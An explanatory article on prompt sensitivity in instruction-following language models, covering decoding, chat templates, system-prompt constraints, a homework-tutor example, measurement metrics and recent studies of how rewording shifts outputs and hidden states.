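# Prompt sensitivity in instruction-following language models: leaked answers, verbosity, repetition and the limits of prompt constraints

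## How a prompt controls a language model

Prompt sensitivity is how much a language model's output changes when someone rewords its prompt without changing the meaning. It mostly affects developers who build products on instruction-following models, such as those behind chat assistants, coding tools and automated tutors. Few of these developers train their own models. They write a system prompt, which comes before the conversation and sets the model's task, manner and limits, and they tend to add another line to it when the product goes wrong. A line that restricts the output, such as a word limit or a ban on giving the solution, is called a prompt constraint. The new line may work at once, do nothing, or fix one fault and cause another, because of how a model generates text from the text it is given.

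### Tokens, logits and temperature

A language model works on tokens: whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Software splits the incoming text into tokens and swaps each one for its number in the vocabulary. From that sequence the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token that could come next. A function with the name softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum, so that every result is positive and together they make 1:

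P(i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a toy example with a vocabulary of four words. The text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program picks one word, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply of two hundred tokens takes about two hundred such rounds. The probabilities in each round depend on all the text before it, including the system prompt, the user's messages and the reply so far.

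There are several ways to pick. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same context always gives the same text, but the text comes out bland and often repetitive. Random sampling draws a token according to its probability, which brings variety and a different problem: a real vocabulary has a long tail of unlikely tokens, and their combined share is big enough for odd words to slip in. The usual compromise is temperature, a number that divides every logit before softmax. In the toy case it has this effect:

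| Temperature | "all" | "the" | "your" | "that" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Unless the temperature is close to zero, the same prompt gives different replies on different runs. OpenAI warns developers of this in its text-generation guide and adds that two snapshots of the same model family can also respond differently to the same prompt. It recommends that developers tie a product to one dated snapshot and write tests for the prompt. If someone edits a prompt and looks at only one reply, any change in that reply might have appeared without the edit.

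### What the model receives

A language model receives a chat as one long sequence rather than as separate messages. *Chat templates*, a documentation page for a widely used Hugging Face software library, shows the conversion. Each message has a role, usually system, user or assistant. The software joins the messages in order and adds special control tokens to mark where each one begins and which role it has. In one example, the system message describes a friendly chatbot that always talks like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues by answering, in pirate dialect, that a human can't eat any. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying. The markers differ between models, even those trained from the same base model, and using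 the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse.

The system prompt is the first part of the text the model processes, not a separate input. It can be as short as a request to answer concisely and correctly, or very long. Jurafsky and Martin give the length of the one for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from the company Anthropic, as 1,700 words. A system prompt changes the context and the values the network computes from it, but not the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training. Examples in a prompt work the same way. Even examples with wrong answers can improve performance, because they help mainly by showing the task and the format.

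The names of the roles vary. According to OpenAI's *Chat*, an API reference page, "developer messages" replace system messages from the o1 models (2024) onwards. Both names refer to text from the developer that the model should follow whatever the user sends. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* suggests that such a message include the assistant's identity, instructions, examples, and any background the model needs. The same guide compares the developer message to a function and the user's message to the function's arguments.

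The comparison helps a developer decide what to put where, but it is a poor guide to reliability. A computer executes a function, so a line that forbids something forbids it every time, whereas a language model does not execute its system prompt. The line "do not state the answer" makes some tokens less probable and others more so, and the size of the effect depends on the rest of the text and on the model's training. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), who tested how well models keep to their system prompts, point out that models learn to prioritize the system prompt over later messages and are not directly programmed to do so, which means the priority can fail by accident as well as under attack. In one of their test cases, the system prompt set up an assistant for cold sales emails and told it not to engage with anything else. The user asked for a cold email to Apple's chief executive about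 a TV subscription that would not cancel. Of two models from 2024, GPT-4o declined and offered help with a sales email, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote the complaint. Mu and colleagues also moved checkable constraints from the user's message to the system message, and found that models that were good at following them in the user's message were not always good at following them in the system message.

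Model developers do train for this priority. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command that gives each instruction a level of authority. Hard rules, mostly about serious harm, are at the top, and neither developers nor users can override them. Developers' instructions rank above users' instructions. Defaults, such as those for tone and style, rank below both and apply until somebody asks for something else. This is a target for training, and OpenAI concedes that its production models do not fully meet it. Training can lag behind the document or teach the model something that conflicts with it, and no training covers every situation that occurs in use.

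### What training contributes

A language model barely follows instructions straight after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict the next token of vast amounts of mostly web text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a 2024 model that had only been pretrained. It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

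The further training is called fine-tuning and, unlike prompting, it changes the model's weights. It usually starts with instruction tuning. Developers collect instructions with good responses and train the model to predict those responses token by token, as in pretraining but on much more selective text. The next stage is preference training. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, usually a language model itself, which gives any response a single score. They then generate responses with the main model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the main model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

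Lambert notes that instruction tuning trains the model to reproduce one particular text, a token at a time, while preference training compares whole responses and also pushes the model away from bad ones. Preference training is therefore good at teaching style and manner, which are hard to write down as rules. It is also easier to get wrong, because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a model optimised hard enough learns the approximation, including quirks such as a bias towards long answers. Recent models go through a further stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics.

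All of this happens before a developer writes the system prompt, so a constraint in the prompt acts on a model that already has strong tendencies. The strongest is probably to answer the question.

### A homework tutor

Suppose a developer building a school mathematics tutor writes this system prompt: "You are a homework tutor. Guide the student towards the solution. Keep replies short. Do not state the answer." A student then asks, "What is x if 3x + 5 = 20?"

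A good reply might be a single question, such as what the student could subtract from both sides. The tutor can easily go wrong in three ways. It can give away the answer, either by writing "x = 5" or by working through every step so that the student only has to copy the last line. It can write a page on linear equations when the student needed one hint. It can also repeat a hint in nearly the same words after the student says it did not help. The constraints also conflict, because the shortest useful reply is "5", while a reply that guides patiently without giving anything away tends to be long.

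A few lines of code can count the words in a reply, but searching for a leaked answer is less dependable. If the answer is 5, a search for that digit would also flag the good hint "subtract 5 from both sides" and would miss a reply that says "five". For checks like this, researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Mu and colleagues used GPT-4o. They wrote a separate grading prompt for each system prompt, listed the relevant rules, and had the judge reason briefly before giving a pass or a fail. On 134 responses that the researchers had also graded by hand, the judge agreed with them 94% of the time. They attribute this agreement to the narrow criteria, so it is weak evidence of how well a judge can decide whether a reply is simply "good". A judge is also a prompted model, so its verdicts can shift with the wording of its own instructions.

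### Rewording and changing the meaning

If the tutor's developer replaces "Do not state the answer" with "Do not give the answer", the tutor should behave as before because the task hasn't changed. If it now gives away more answers, that is prompt sensitivity, and it is a defect. But if the developer writes "Do not state the answer until the student has tried twice", the tutor should behave differently, since the purpose of a prompt is to control what the model does. People often describe both cases by saying that models are "sensitive to prompts", which makes the intended response sound like a defect too.

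The size of an edit to a prompt does not distinguish the effect of changing its meaning from the effect of changing only its wording. Deleting the word "not" reverses the tutor's last instruction, while a complete rewrite of the prompt can leave its meaning intact. Both effects also reach the output in the same way, by shifting the logits.

In an invented example, the tutor's reply can begin only with "x", which leads to "x = 5", or with "What", which leads to a question. Without the constraint, "x" has a logit of 2 and "What" a logit of 1, so softmax gives the leaked answer a probability of 73%. Adding "Do not state the answer" lowers the logit of "x" by 4, and the probability drops to 5%. A synonymous line that lowers the logit by only 3 leaves the probability at 12%. Both lines make a leak much less likely, but the second tutor gives away the answer more than twice as often as the first,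 and a human reader could not tell why from the wording. Once the model produces "x", that word becomes part of the context, and "= 5" is by far the most likely continuation.

Telling the two effects apart in a real model requires measuring direction as well as size. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) tried this on small open models in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*. They kept the test items, the decoding procedure and the output format fixed and varied only the instructions. In one experiment, the model saw two sentences and had to decide whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or neither. One prompt stated the task plainly. Three others directed attention to support, contradiction and missing information, respectively.

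Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model, recognised 81% of the contradictions with the plain prompt and 97% with the contradiction prompt. The missing-information prompt raised its score on the "neither" pairs from 89% to 97%, but cut its score on contradictions to 54% and its overall accuracy from 86% to 75%. An instruction can therefore have the intended effect and still lower accuracy on other kinds of pairs.

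Kim and colleagues also counted how many items received different labels under different prompts. The share was 24% for Qwen3-4B and 57% for SmolLM2-1.7B, an even smaller model from 2024. On average, each prompt improved recognition of the relation it emphasised, by 8 percentage points in Qwen3-4B and 18 in SmolLM2, as would be expected if the models were responding to the prompts' meaning rather than merely being unstable. The researchers acknowledge, however, that they did not test families of paraphrases. Without several wordings of the contradiction prompt, the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from the prompt's meaning and how much from its particular words.

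Synonyms are seldom exact, so paraphrasing a prompt can change its meaning. Most people would call "Guide the student" and "Help the student" the same instruction, but helping with homework may well include solving the problem. A tutoring model that leaks more answers when "Guide" is replaced with "Help" could be responding sensibly to a real difference. Evaluators have to establish that two prompts mean the same thing before they count a change in output as a defect.

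## How prompt sensitivity is measured, and how large it is

To measure prompt sensitivity, an evaluator writes several prompts with the same meaning, runs the same test questions through each, and compares the results. Most studies vary the template, which is the fixed wording and layout around each question. Estimates range from a fraction of a percentage point to 76 points. Some of that range reflects real differences between models. The rest comes from how researchers score answers and whether they compare averages or individual answers.

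### Spread, standard deviation and rank correlation

In this invented example, three models answer the same questions with four templates. The first four rows give accuracy in per cent.

| Template | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 74 | 70 |
| 2 | 78 | 75 | 60 |
| 3 | 62 | 73 | 71 |
| 4 | 76 | 74 | 67 |
| Mean | 74 | 74 | 67 |
| Spread | 18 | 2 | 11 |
| Standard deviation | 7.1 | 0.7 | 4.3 |

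The spread is the gap between the best and the worst template. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, write it as

spread = maxᵢ m(pᵢ, D) − minᵢ m(pᵢ, D)

where m(pᵢ, D) is the model's score with template pᵢ on dataset D. It is easy to read, but it depends on only two templates and can only grow as the evaluator tries more of them. A spread over 10 templates is therefore not comparable with one over 300. The standard deviation uses every template:

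σ = √( Σᵢ (Aᵢ − Ā)² / n )

Here Aᵢ is the accuracy with template i, Ā is the mean, and n is the number of templates. Models A and B have the same mean accuracy, but A's result depends far more on which template the evaluator picked.

The choice of template can also change which model looks best. Template 1 puts the models in the order A, B, C, and template 3 in the order B, C, A. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two such orders agree:

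ρ = 1 − 6 Σₖ dₖ² / (K(K² − 1))

K is the number of models and dₖ is the difference between model k's two ranks. ρ ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed orders. For templates 1 and 3 the differences are 2, 1 and 1, so ρ is 1 − 36/24, or −0.5. The average over all six pairs of templates is 0.25.

Kendall's W does the same job for all the templates at once:

W = 12 Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

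In this formula, m is the number of templates, n is the number of models, Rᵢ is the sum of model i's ranks across the templates, and R̄ is the mean of those sums. W is 1 when every template gives the same ranking and 0 when the rankings show no overall agreement. The rank sums in the example are 6, 7 and 11, so W is 0.44.

### Measures of individual answers

All of these start from accuracy, so they need correct answers to compare with, and they miss a model that swaps one wrong answer for another. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, proposed two measures for classification tasks, in which a model assigns one of L labels to a text. They took 30 wordings of the same instruction and recorded the label that each one produced for a text x. The shares of the labels form a distribution p(y|x). Sensitivity is the entropy of that distribution, scaled to lie between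 0 and 1:

S(x) = −Σ p(y|x) ln p(y|x) / ln L

If every wording produces the same label, sensitivity is 0, even when the label is wrong. If the wordings divide evenly among all the labels, it is 1. A developer can compute it from real user messages without knowing the right labels. Consistency does need them, because it compares two texts x and x′ that belong to the same class:

consistency(x, x′) = 1 − ½ Σ |p(y|x) − p(y|x′)|

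Suppose the homework tutor sorts students' messages into "question", "attempt" and "off topic", and the developer tries ten wordings of the sorting instruction. One attempted solution gets the label "attempt" all ten times, so its sensitivity is 0. Another gets "attempt" five times and "question" five times, so its sensitivity is ln 2 / ln 3, or about 0.63. The consistency between the two messages is 0.5. When sensitivity and consistency are both high, the rewordings cause the same mistakes across messages of the same category, which suggests that the prompt is the problem. Low consistency suggests that the problem is in particular messages or in the model.

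Errica and colleagues used sensitivity to find and fix a gap in a prompt. Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, had to sort questions by the kind of answer they called for. The ten most sensitive questions all asked for dates, but the prompt did not say which class dates belonged to, so the model's labels varied with the wording. Across the 30 wordings, it labelled these ten questions correctly 152 times out of 300. After the researchers added one sentence saying that dates belong to the class "Number", it was right 259 times.

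Free text needs another approach, since two replies almost never match word for word. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, take the reply a model gave to one prompt and compute how probable the same reply would have been after a different prompt with the same intent:

ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) |log( P(yⱼ|xᵢ) / P(yⱼ|xⱼ) )|

Here N is the number of prompts, yⱼ is the reply to prompt xⱼ, and Lⱼ is the length of that reply in tokens. The index registers changes in the model's confidence even when the reply stays the same, but computing it requires access to the model's probabilities. Across eight small open models from 2023 and 2024, changing the template had the largest effect on multiple-choice questions, while paraphrasing usually had the largest effect on open-ended tasks. A tutor's replies are open-ended, so results from multiple-choice tests may not predict well how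 it will respond to a reworded instruction.

### Large effects in early models

Sclar and colleagues got the figure of 76 points by varying the prompt's format without changing any words. They varied the separator after a field name such as "Passage", the capitalization, the spacing, and the numbering of the options. Testing every combination on every question would have taken too much compute, so they wrote a search procedure, FormatSpread. It uses half its evaluations to look for the best format and half to look for the worst. It tries formats on small batches of questions, then runs more batches on those that look best or worst so far.

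The 76-point spread was the largest the researchers found, and it came from LLaMA-2-13B on a single task. With ten random formats for each of 53 tasks, the median spread was 7.5 points. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points over 320 formats, with a maximum of 56. Even a spread of a few points can change which of two models scores higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points with one format, a different format put the other model ahead by at least 2 points 14% of the time.

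In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) changed the wording of task instructions. They used GPT-3.5 to generate paraphrases, removed the faulty ones by hand, and kept an average of more than 170 per task. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks, in about 6.5 million runs. On ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word that does not contain a given letter, Kendall's W was between 0.27 and 0.54, where 1 would mean that every wording ranked the models in the same order. One model, T0pp, ranked first of eleven with one wording of a reasoning task and ninth with another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. A difference in meaning between the two words is unlikely to explain why the change helped one model and hurt the other.

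Those examples are extremes from a very large set, and each template was tested on only 100 questions, so chance affected some of the rankings. Still, the differences between templates were statistically significant on 21 of 25 tasks.

In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) paraphrased whole user requests ten times each and checked the paraphrases by hand. A GPT-4 judge compared each model reply with GPT-4's own. Llama-2-70B-chat had a win rate of 54.9% on the best wording of each request and 9.4% on the worst, a gap of 45 points.

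That gap differs from Sclar's spread because Cao and colleagues picked the best and worst wording separately for each request and then averaged, so no single style of prompting produces either figure. Taking the highest and lowest of eleven scores also means that any noise in the judge's scoring widens the gap. The gap still describes a real risk for a user with one request, who cannot know which wording will do badly. The researchers could not predict this either, since the worst wordings for one model were hardly ever the worst for all the others. Increasing model size did not reduce sensitivity in Llama 2, where the average win rate rose from 20% to 29% between the 7B and 70B versions and the standard deviation across wordings rose from 13 to 16 points.

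### Is the scoring at fault?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argued that much of language models' prompt sensitivity came from how their answers were scored, though by then many researchers treated it as a basic weakness of the models. Many multiple-choice evaluations count the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice, without having it write an answer. Evaluations of written answers often search the reply for an expected pattern. In both cases, a prompt template can change the form of the answer and lower the score even when the model would have got the question right.

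Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, three of them multiple-choice. Four of the models were small open ones from 2024, and three were commercial (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Each benchmark had twelve prompt templates, which differed in wording, option labels and instructions for giving the answer. Where they could, they scored the results twice, once with the usual rigid method and once with an LLM judge. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and marked whether the reply matched the correct answer.

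On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under rigid scoring ran from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge the standard deviation fell to 0.005, around a mean of 90%. When Gemma-2 could write its answer, in other words, it did about as well with every template as the rigid method had shown for the best one. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for the judged scores. Twelve values with that standard deviation cannot lie so far apart, so 0.017 is more likely.)

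Rankings also became more stable. Among the four open models, the average rank correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Hua and colleagues also report 0.90 for GPQA Diamond, but that figure also includes the three commercial models. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, a program that recognises equivalent expressions gave results as stable as the judge's, so the problem was crude matching rather than automatic scoring in general.

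This is a strong objection to the findings of Sclar and colleagues, who mostly scored options by their probability, and to part of Mizrahi's, who required exact matches on many tasks. It does not refute Cao's result, because that already came from an LLM judge. Cao's judge rated the quality of a reply, while Hua's checked whether it contained the right answer, and quality may well vary more across prompts.

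That difference limits how useful Hua's result is to a product developer. A judge that checks only for correctness would pass a tutor that writes "x = 5" under every template, even though the tutor fails each time by giving away the answer. It would also pass a reply that software cannot read. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) gives an example involving a patient whose symptoms suggested chronic lung disease. The prompt asked for the fields "answer" and "explanation". After a change of vocabulary, the model still gave the right diagnosis, but under the name "My answer is", so a program looking for "answer" would have found nothing. The rigid score is the relevant one for that program's developer.

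The judge's own prompt is another source of variation. Hua and colleagues got nearly identical results from a second judge, which is reassuring for tasks that compare a reply with a known answer. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied judging more broadly, using 50 versions of judge prompts sorted by features such as the judge's assigned role and the grammar of the instruction. It found no feature that consistently made different judge models agree more.

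### Stable averages and unstable answers

Hua and colleagues also had people check one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. The answers were either all right or all wrong on 73% of the questions overall, 88% of the short factual questions and 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions. The researchers read this as evidence of stability, but it also means that on more than a quarter of the questions, some templates produced a right answer and others a wrong one. Results were mixed in this way on 14% of the questions for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, where average accuracy hardly changed.

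Both results can hold because the changes cancel out. Suppose a model answers questions 1 to 8 of a ten-question test correctly with one template, and questions 3 to 10 correctly with another. Accuracy is 80% with both, so the spread is zero, but four of the ten questions have changed between right and wrong, and a student who asks one of those four gets a correct answer with only one of the templates.

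Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis on training models to resist rewording, measures how much the average hides. The global span is the ordinary spread between the best and the worst template. The local span takes the gap between the best and the worst template for each question separately and then averages those gaps, much as Cao and colleagues did. The global span can never exceed the local one. What remains is the interaction between template and question:

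interaction fraction = 1 − global span / local span

In the ten-question example, the global span is 0 and the local span is 0.4, so the fraction is 1. Neither template is better overall, and all of the variation comes from which template is paired with which question. If the second template had got only questions 1 to 4 right, both spans would be 0.4 and the fraction would be 0, because the second template would simply be worse.

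Sadrieh computed the fraction on eleven datasets with 5 to 15 templates each. It averaged 54%, so a comparison of template averages would miss more than half of the measured variability on individual questions. On HellaSwag, where models choose the likeliest continuation of a text, the fraction was only 15%, because a few templates did badly on nearly every question. Sadrieh tested only small models that he or she had fine-tuned, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the fraction fell from 66% for the smaller Qwen model to 41% for the larger one. The score measured word overlap with a reference answer, so a correct reply in different words would have counted as variation.

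Larger models show the same pattern. *SCORE* (2025) tested models on AGIEval, a collection of questions from human entrance and qualification exams, using ten prompts. The accuracy of Llama-3.1 405B, the largest open 2024 model in the comparison, ranged from 74.7% to 77.9%. Its consistency rate, which reflects how often answers agree from one prompt to another, was 86.1%, compared with 59.7% for the 8B version.

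Running the same prompt many times does not reveal this kind of instability. *When Stability Fails*, a 2026 study of scientific decisions, had models pick the 20 most important genes from fixed experimental results. Each of two similar prompts produced lists that were highly stable from run to run, but the lists differed between the prompts. The prompts emphasized the criteria slightly differently, so some of that difference may be legitimate.

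### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Layout can still change scores substantially. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt, trying 30 punctuation marks and symbols. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, scores varied by 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. The researchers could make any of the models they compared rank first by choosing the character. Llama-3.1-70B scored higher than the 8B version overall, but its scores were no more stable.

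GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, had the largest spread, from 33% with a question mark to 79% with an at sign. Its mean was 69%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance, so the model was fairly steady over most of the characters but failed badly on at least one. Naming the separator in the prompt helped, and raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 14 points. Su and colleagues used a public leaderboard's code and no LLM judge, so Hua's objection that some of the lost points may be correct answers in an unexpected form could apply here.

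Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, did use a judge and covered a much wider range of tasks. They took 12,000 instructions for writing, coding, mathematics and other work, and had a model write ten variants of each, for a total of 132,000 prompts including the originals. Another model answered them all, and a third scored the answers from 1 to 100. The standard deviation of the scores within each group of eleven prompts was typically around 13 points for code and 9 for creative writing. Scores varied less for instructions with higher averages, and a straight line fitted to the data explained 70% of the variance between groups.

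Xie and colleagues call that relationship a scaling law, which is too strong. A single bad answer both lowers its group's average and raises the standard deviation, and a group with an average close to 100 has little room to vary. The size of the variation is also doubtful. Only some of the variants were paraphrases. Others added typing errors, irrelevant stories, or vague phrases such as "roughly", which can change what a good answer looks like. The judge was also told to use the whole scale and to give different scores even to answers that differed only slightly, so it would find variation whether or not the differences mattered.

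The same study tried to reduce this variation by adding technical terms and explicit directions to prompts. The standard deviation fell in all six kinds of task, but average scores also fell in creative writing and health. In one example, a request for a function that sorts a list was changed to name a particular sorting method. The more specific request leaves less room for variation, but a developer can write it only after deciding what the product should produce.

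Alkaeed's healthcare study raises the same problem of meaning in a setting where mistakes are dangerous. The model kept its diagnosis of the lung patient when the vocabulary changed, but wrongly answered "pulmonary oedema" when Alkaeed rearranged the sentences. In general, the study found that models handle synonyms better than changes of structure. It is weak evidence about current systems because it tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and older medical models. Its synonyms are also not always accurate. One example replaces "auscultation", which is listening to the body, with "stethoscope".

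### Tests on recent frontier models

On questions with one right answer, the best models now score so high that changing the prompt can make little difference. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested several models on 1,037 questions from the American law school entrance test with no system prompt, with an expert persona, and with a constrained format. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro between 97.8% and 98.6%. Individual answers must also be stable at this accuracy, because if two prompts each produce 2% errors, at most 4% of the questions can switch between right and wrong. These results don't establish that the same models would be as stable on harder questions.

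*Brittlebench* (2026) tested models on deliberately altered prompts. Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as open models did when the researchers changed words or added context, although padding the prompt had little effect. GPT-5 was also sensitive, but it often ran with minimal reasoning to save computation, so its scores probably understate its ability.

Studies of behaviour other than correctness are more relevant to a tutor, but their results differ. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested how often models put a protected subject first when making a decision. It compared 262 questions with one paraphrase each, which two other models had checked, and found no reliable change in any of the four models it tested. This result is again an average, so opposite changes on individual questions would cancel out.

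*AfriSyCo* (2026), a benchmark for African-language content, measured how far models go along with an answer because the prompt asserts it. The effect had the same direction in three families of prompts, but its size ranged from 20 to 42.5 percentage points. In a separate test in Twi, a language of Ghana, a paraphrase cut the rate at which the small model Qwen3-8B chose the suggested answer from 71% to 4%. A developer who tested the model with only one of these wordings could have concluded either that it usually accepts suggested answers or that it almost never does.

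*AlienBench* (2026), the most recent of these tests, asked models to imagine a creature from another planet, in six wordings, and scored the structural novelty of the results. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged between 3.8 and 6.6 depending on the wording, and GPT-6 Astra between 2.1 and 5.1. Claude scored highest of the four models with the original prompt but third with "Envision a creature found on an alien world." With only ten responses per wording, chance may explain some of the reordering. All four models scored higher than with the original when the prompt specified "a planet other than Earth". This seems to be a sensible response to a hint that the creature should not resemble anything on Earth, rather than a sign of instability.

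## Why small wording changes move the output

Rewording a prompt can change the output only by changing the numbers the model computes from the text, because the model's weights stay the same. Those numbers change whenever the tokens do, even if a human reader would notice no difference in meaning. Whether the output changes too depends on how the network's layers transform the difference, how close the competing tokens were in probability, and what the model learned in training to associate with the phrasing.

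### Two prompts inside the network

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and each layer of the network then updates the vectors. Researchers call the vector at a given layer a hidden state. The model computes the logits for the next token from the final hidden state at the last position in the text.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, pick a layer and treat the rest of the network as a function. Its input is the hidden state h and its output is the log-probability of one particular next token y, written log π(y|h). Two prompts with the same meaning produce hidden states h₀ and h₁. If these are close together, a straight-line approximation (the first-order Taylor expansion) gives the change in log-probability:

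log π(y|h₁) − log π(y|h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

Here g is the gradient at h₀, which records how fast the log-probability changes with each number in the hidden state. The dot product on the right equals the length of g, times the distance between the hidden states, times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A cosine always lies between −1 and 1, which gives an upper bound, known as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

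|log π(y|h₁) − log π(y|h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The bound is itself approximate, because it inherits the error of the straight line.

Suppose the gradient has length 0.25 and the hidden states are 2 apart. The bound is then 0.5, so the token's probability can change by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. A token with a probability of 30% after the first prompt could have between 18% and 49% after the second. In the earlier tutor example, two synonymous bans gave leak probabilities of 5% and 12%, a change of about 0.9 in log-probability, which a bound of 0.5 would have ruled out.

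Liu and Chu measured the gradient and the distance in eleven models, using 12 templates and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not by enough to compensate, so the bound rose. They contrast this with an image classifier, which moved pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. They conclude that language models spread out prompts that a classifier would bring together.

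The two sets of distances are not quite comparable, because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1 before measuring, which limits the distance between them to 2. They cannot have done the same for the language models, where they measured a distance of 70. In most current language models, each layer adds its update to the hidden state without rescaling the total, so hidden states get longer with depth, as Xiang (2026) notes in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*. Some of the increase in distance may therefore come from the vectors getting longer.

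They also compared kinds of edit, changing one to three places in a prompt. In most models and datasets, typing errors moved the hidden state furthest, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then synonyms. Their explanation is that a typing error breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, while a synonym leaves most of the prompt's tokens unchanged. By this measure, "Do not sttae the answer" is probably further from the tutor's original instruction than "Do not give the answer".

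### What the bound can and cannot show

An upper bound of 20 allows an enormous change in probability, but it also allows no change at all. If the difference between the hidden states is at right angles to the gradient, the cosine is 0 and the log-probability stays the same to first order, however far apart the states are. The linear approximation is also reliable only over short distances, and 70 may not be short enough. Within each family of models, the bound rose with a measured sensitivity score, but each family had only two or three members.

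The causal claim rests on another experiment, in which Liu and Chu ran one prompt up to a chosen layer, replaced its hidden state with the one from a second prompt, and ran the remaining layers. This sets the distance between the two hidden states at that layer to zero. For Qwen1.5-4B on school science questions, the log-probability of the correct option differed between prompts by an average of 2.49 without the intervention, a probability ratio of about 12. Replacing the hidden state a quarter of the way through the network reduced the difference to 1.66, halfway through to 1.06, and three quarters of the way through to 0.73, a ratio of about 2. The intervention reduced sensitivity at every depth in all eleven models.

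So the effect of a rewording passes through the hidden state, and the experiment measures how much does so at each depth. It cannot show that the distance between states matters rather than the direction, because overwriting the state removes both. The 12 templates also ask for different things. Some end in "Answer:" or request a single letter, while others only ask the question, which makes a letter a less natural next token. Part of the 2.49 is therefore a reasonable response to a different request. None of the models had more than 4 billion parameters, and the oldest, GPT-2, dates from 2019.

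In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar approximation under harder conditions on Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B. They started with 500 multiple-choice questions, each with six rewrites. For each model, they kept the questions it answered correctly in their original form. Qwen3-32B failed on 193 of the 2,394 remaining rewrites, or 8%. They then measured how well various quantities predict which rewrites fail. Each quantity's score is the probability that it ranks a random failure as riskier than a random success, so guessing scores 0.5.

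A straight-line estimate from the middle of the network scored 0.683. The margin on the original question, which is the gap between the logits of the correct option and the strongest wrong one, did much better. It scored 0.869 without using any information about the rewrite. Combining the margin with the distance between the hidden states at layer 52 and the growth of that distance by layer 54 gave 0.953. This last score is probably somewhat too high, since the researchers chose those layers using the same questions. Distance is informative, but almost any rewording could change the answer to a question that the model only just got right.

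They also tested direction separately from size. In 72 failed rewrites, they moved the hidden state at layer 54 halfway back towards the state for the original question, and 51% of the answers became correct. Moves of the same length in random directions corrected 3% of the answers.

The harmful direction also depends on more than the wording. In a later experiment on logical reasoning questions, Hu and colleagues presented the answer options in four different orders. Of the 32 rewrites that caused a failure in at least one order, 28 did so in only one, and none did so in all four. This fits Cao and colleagues' finding that nobody could pick out the bad wordings in advance. In the first experiment, an AI screen judged that three of the six types of rewrite had altered the task, which is a weakness, though the predictions worked about equally well on the rewrites that passed.

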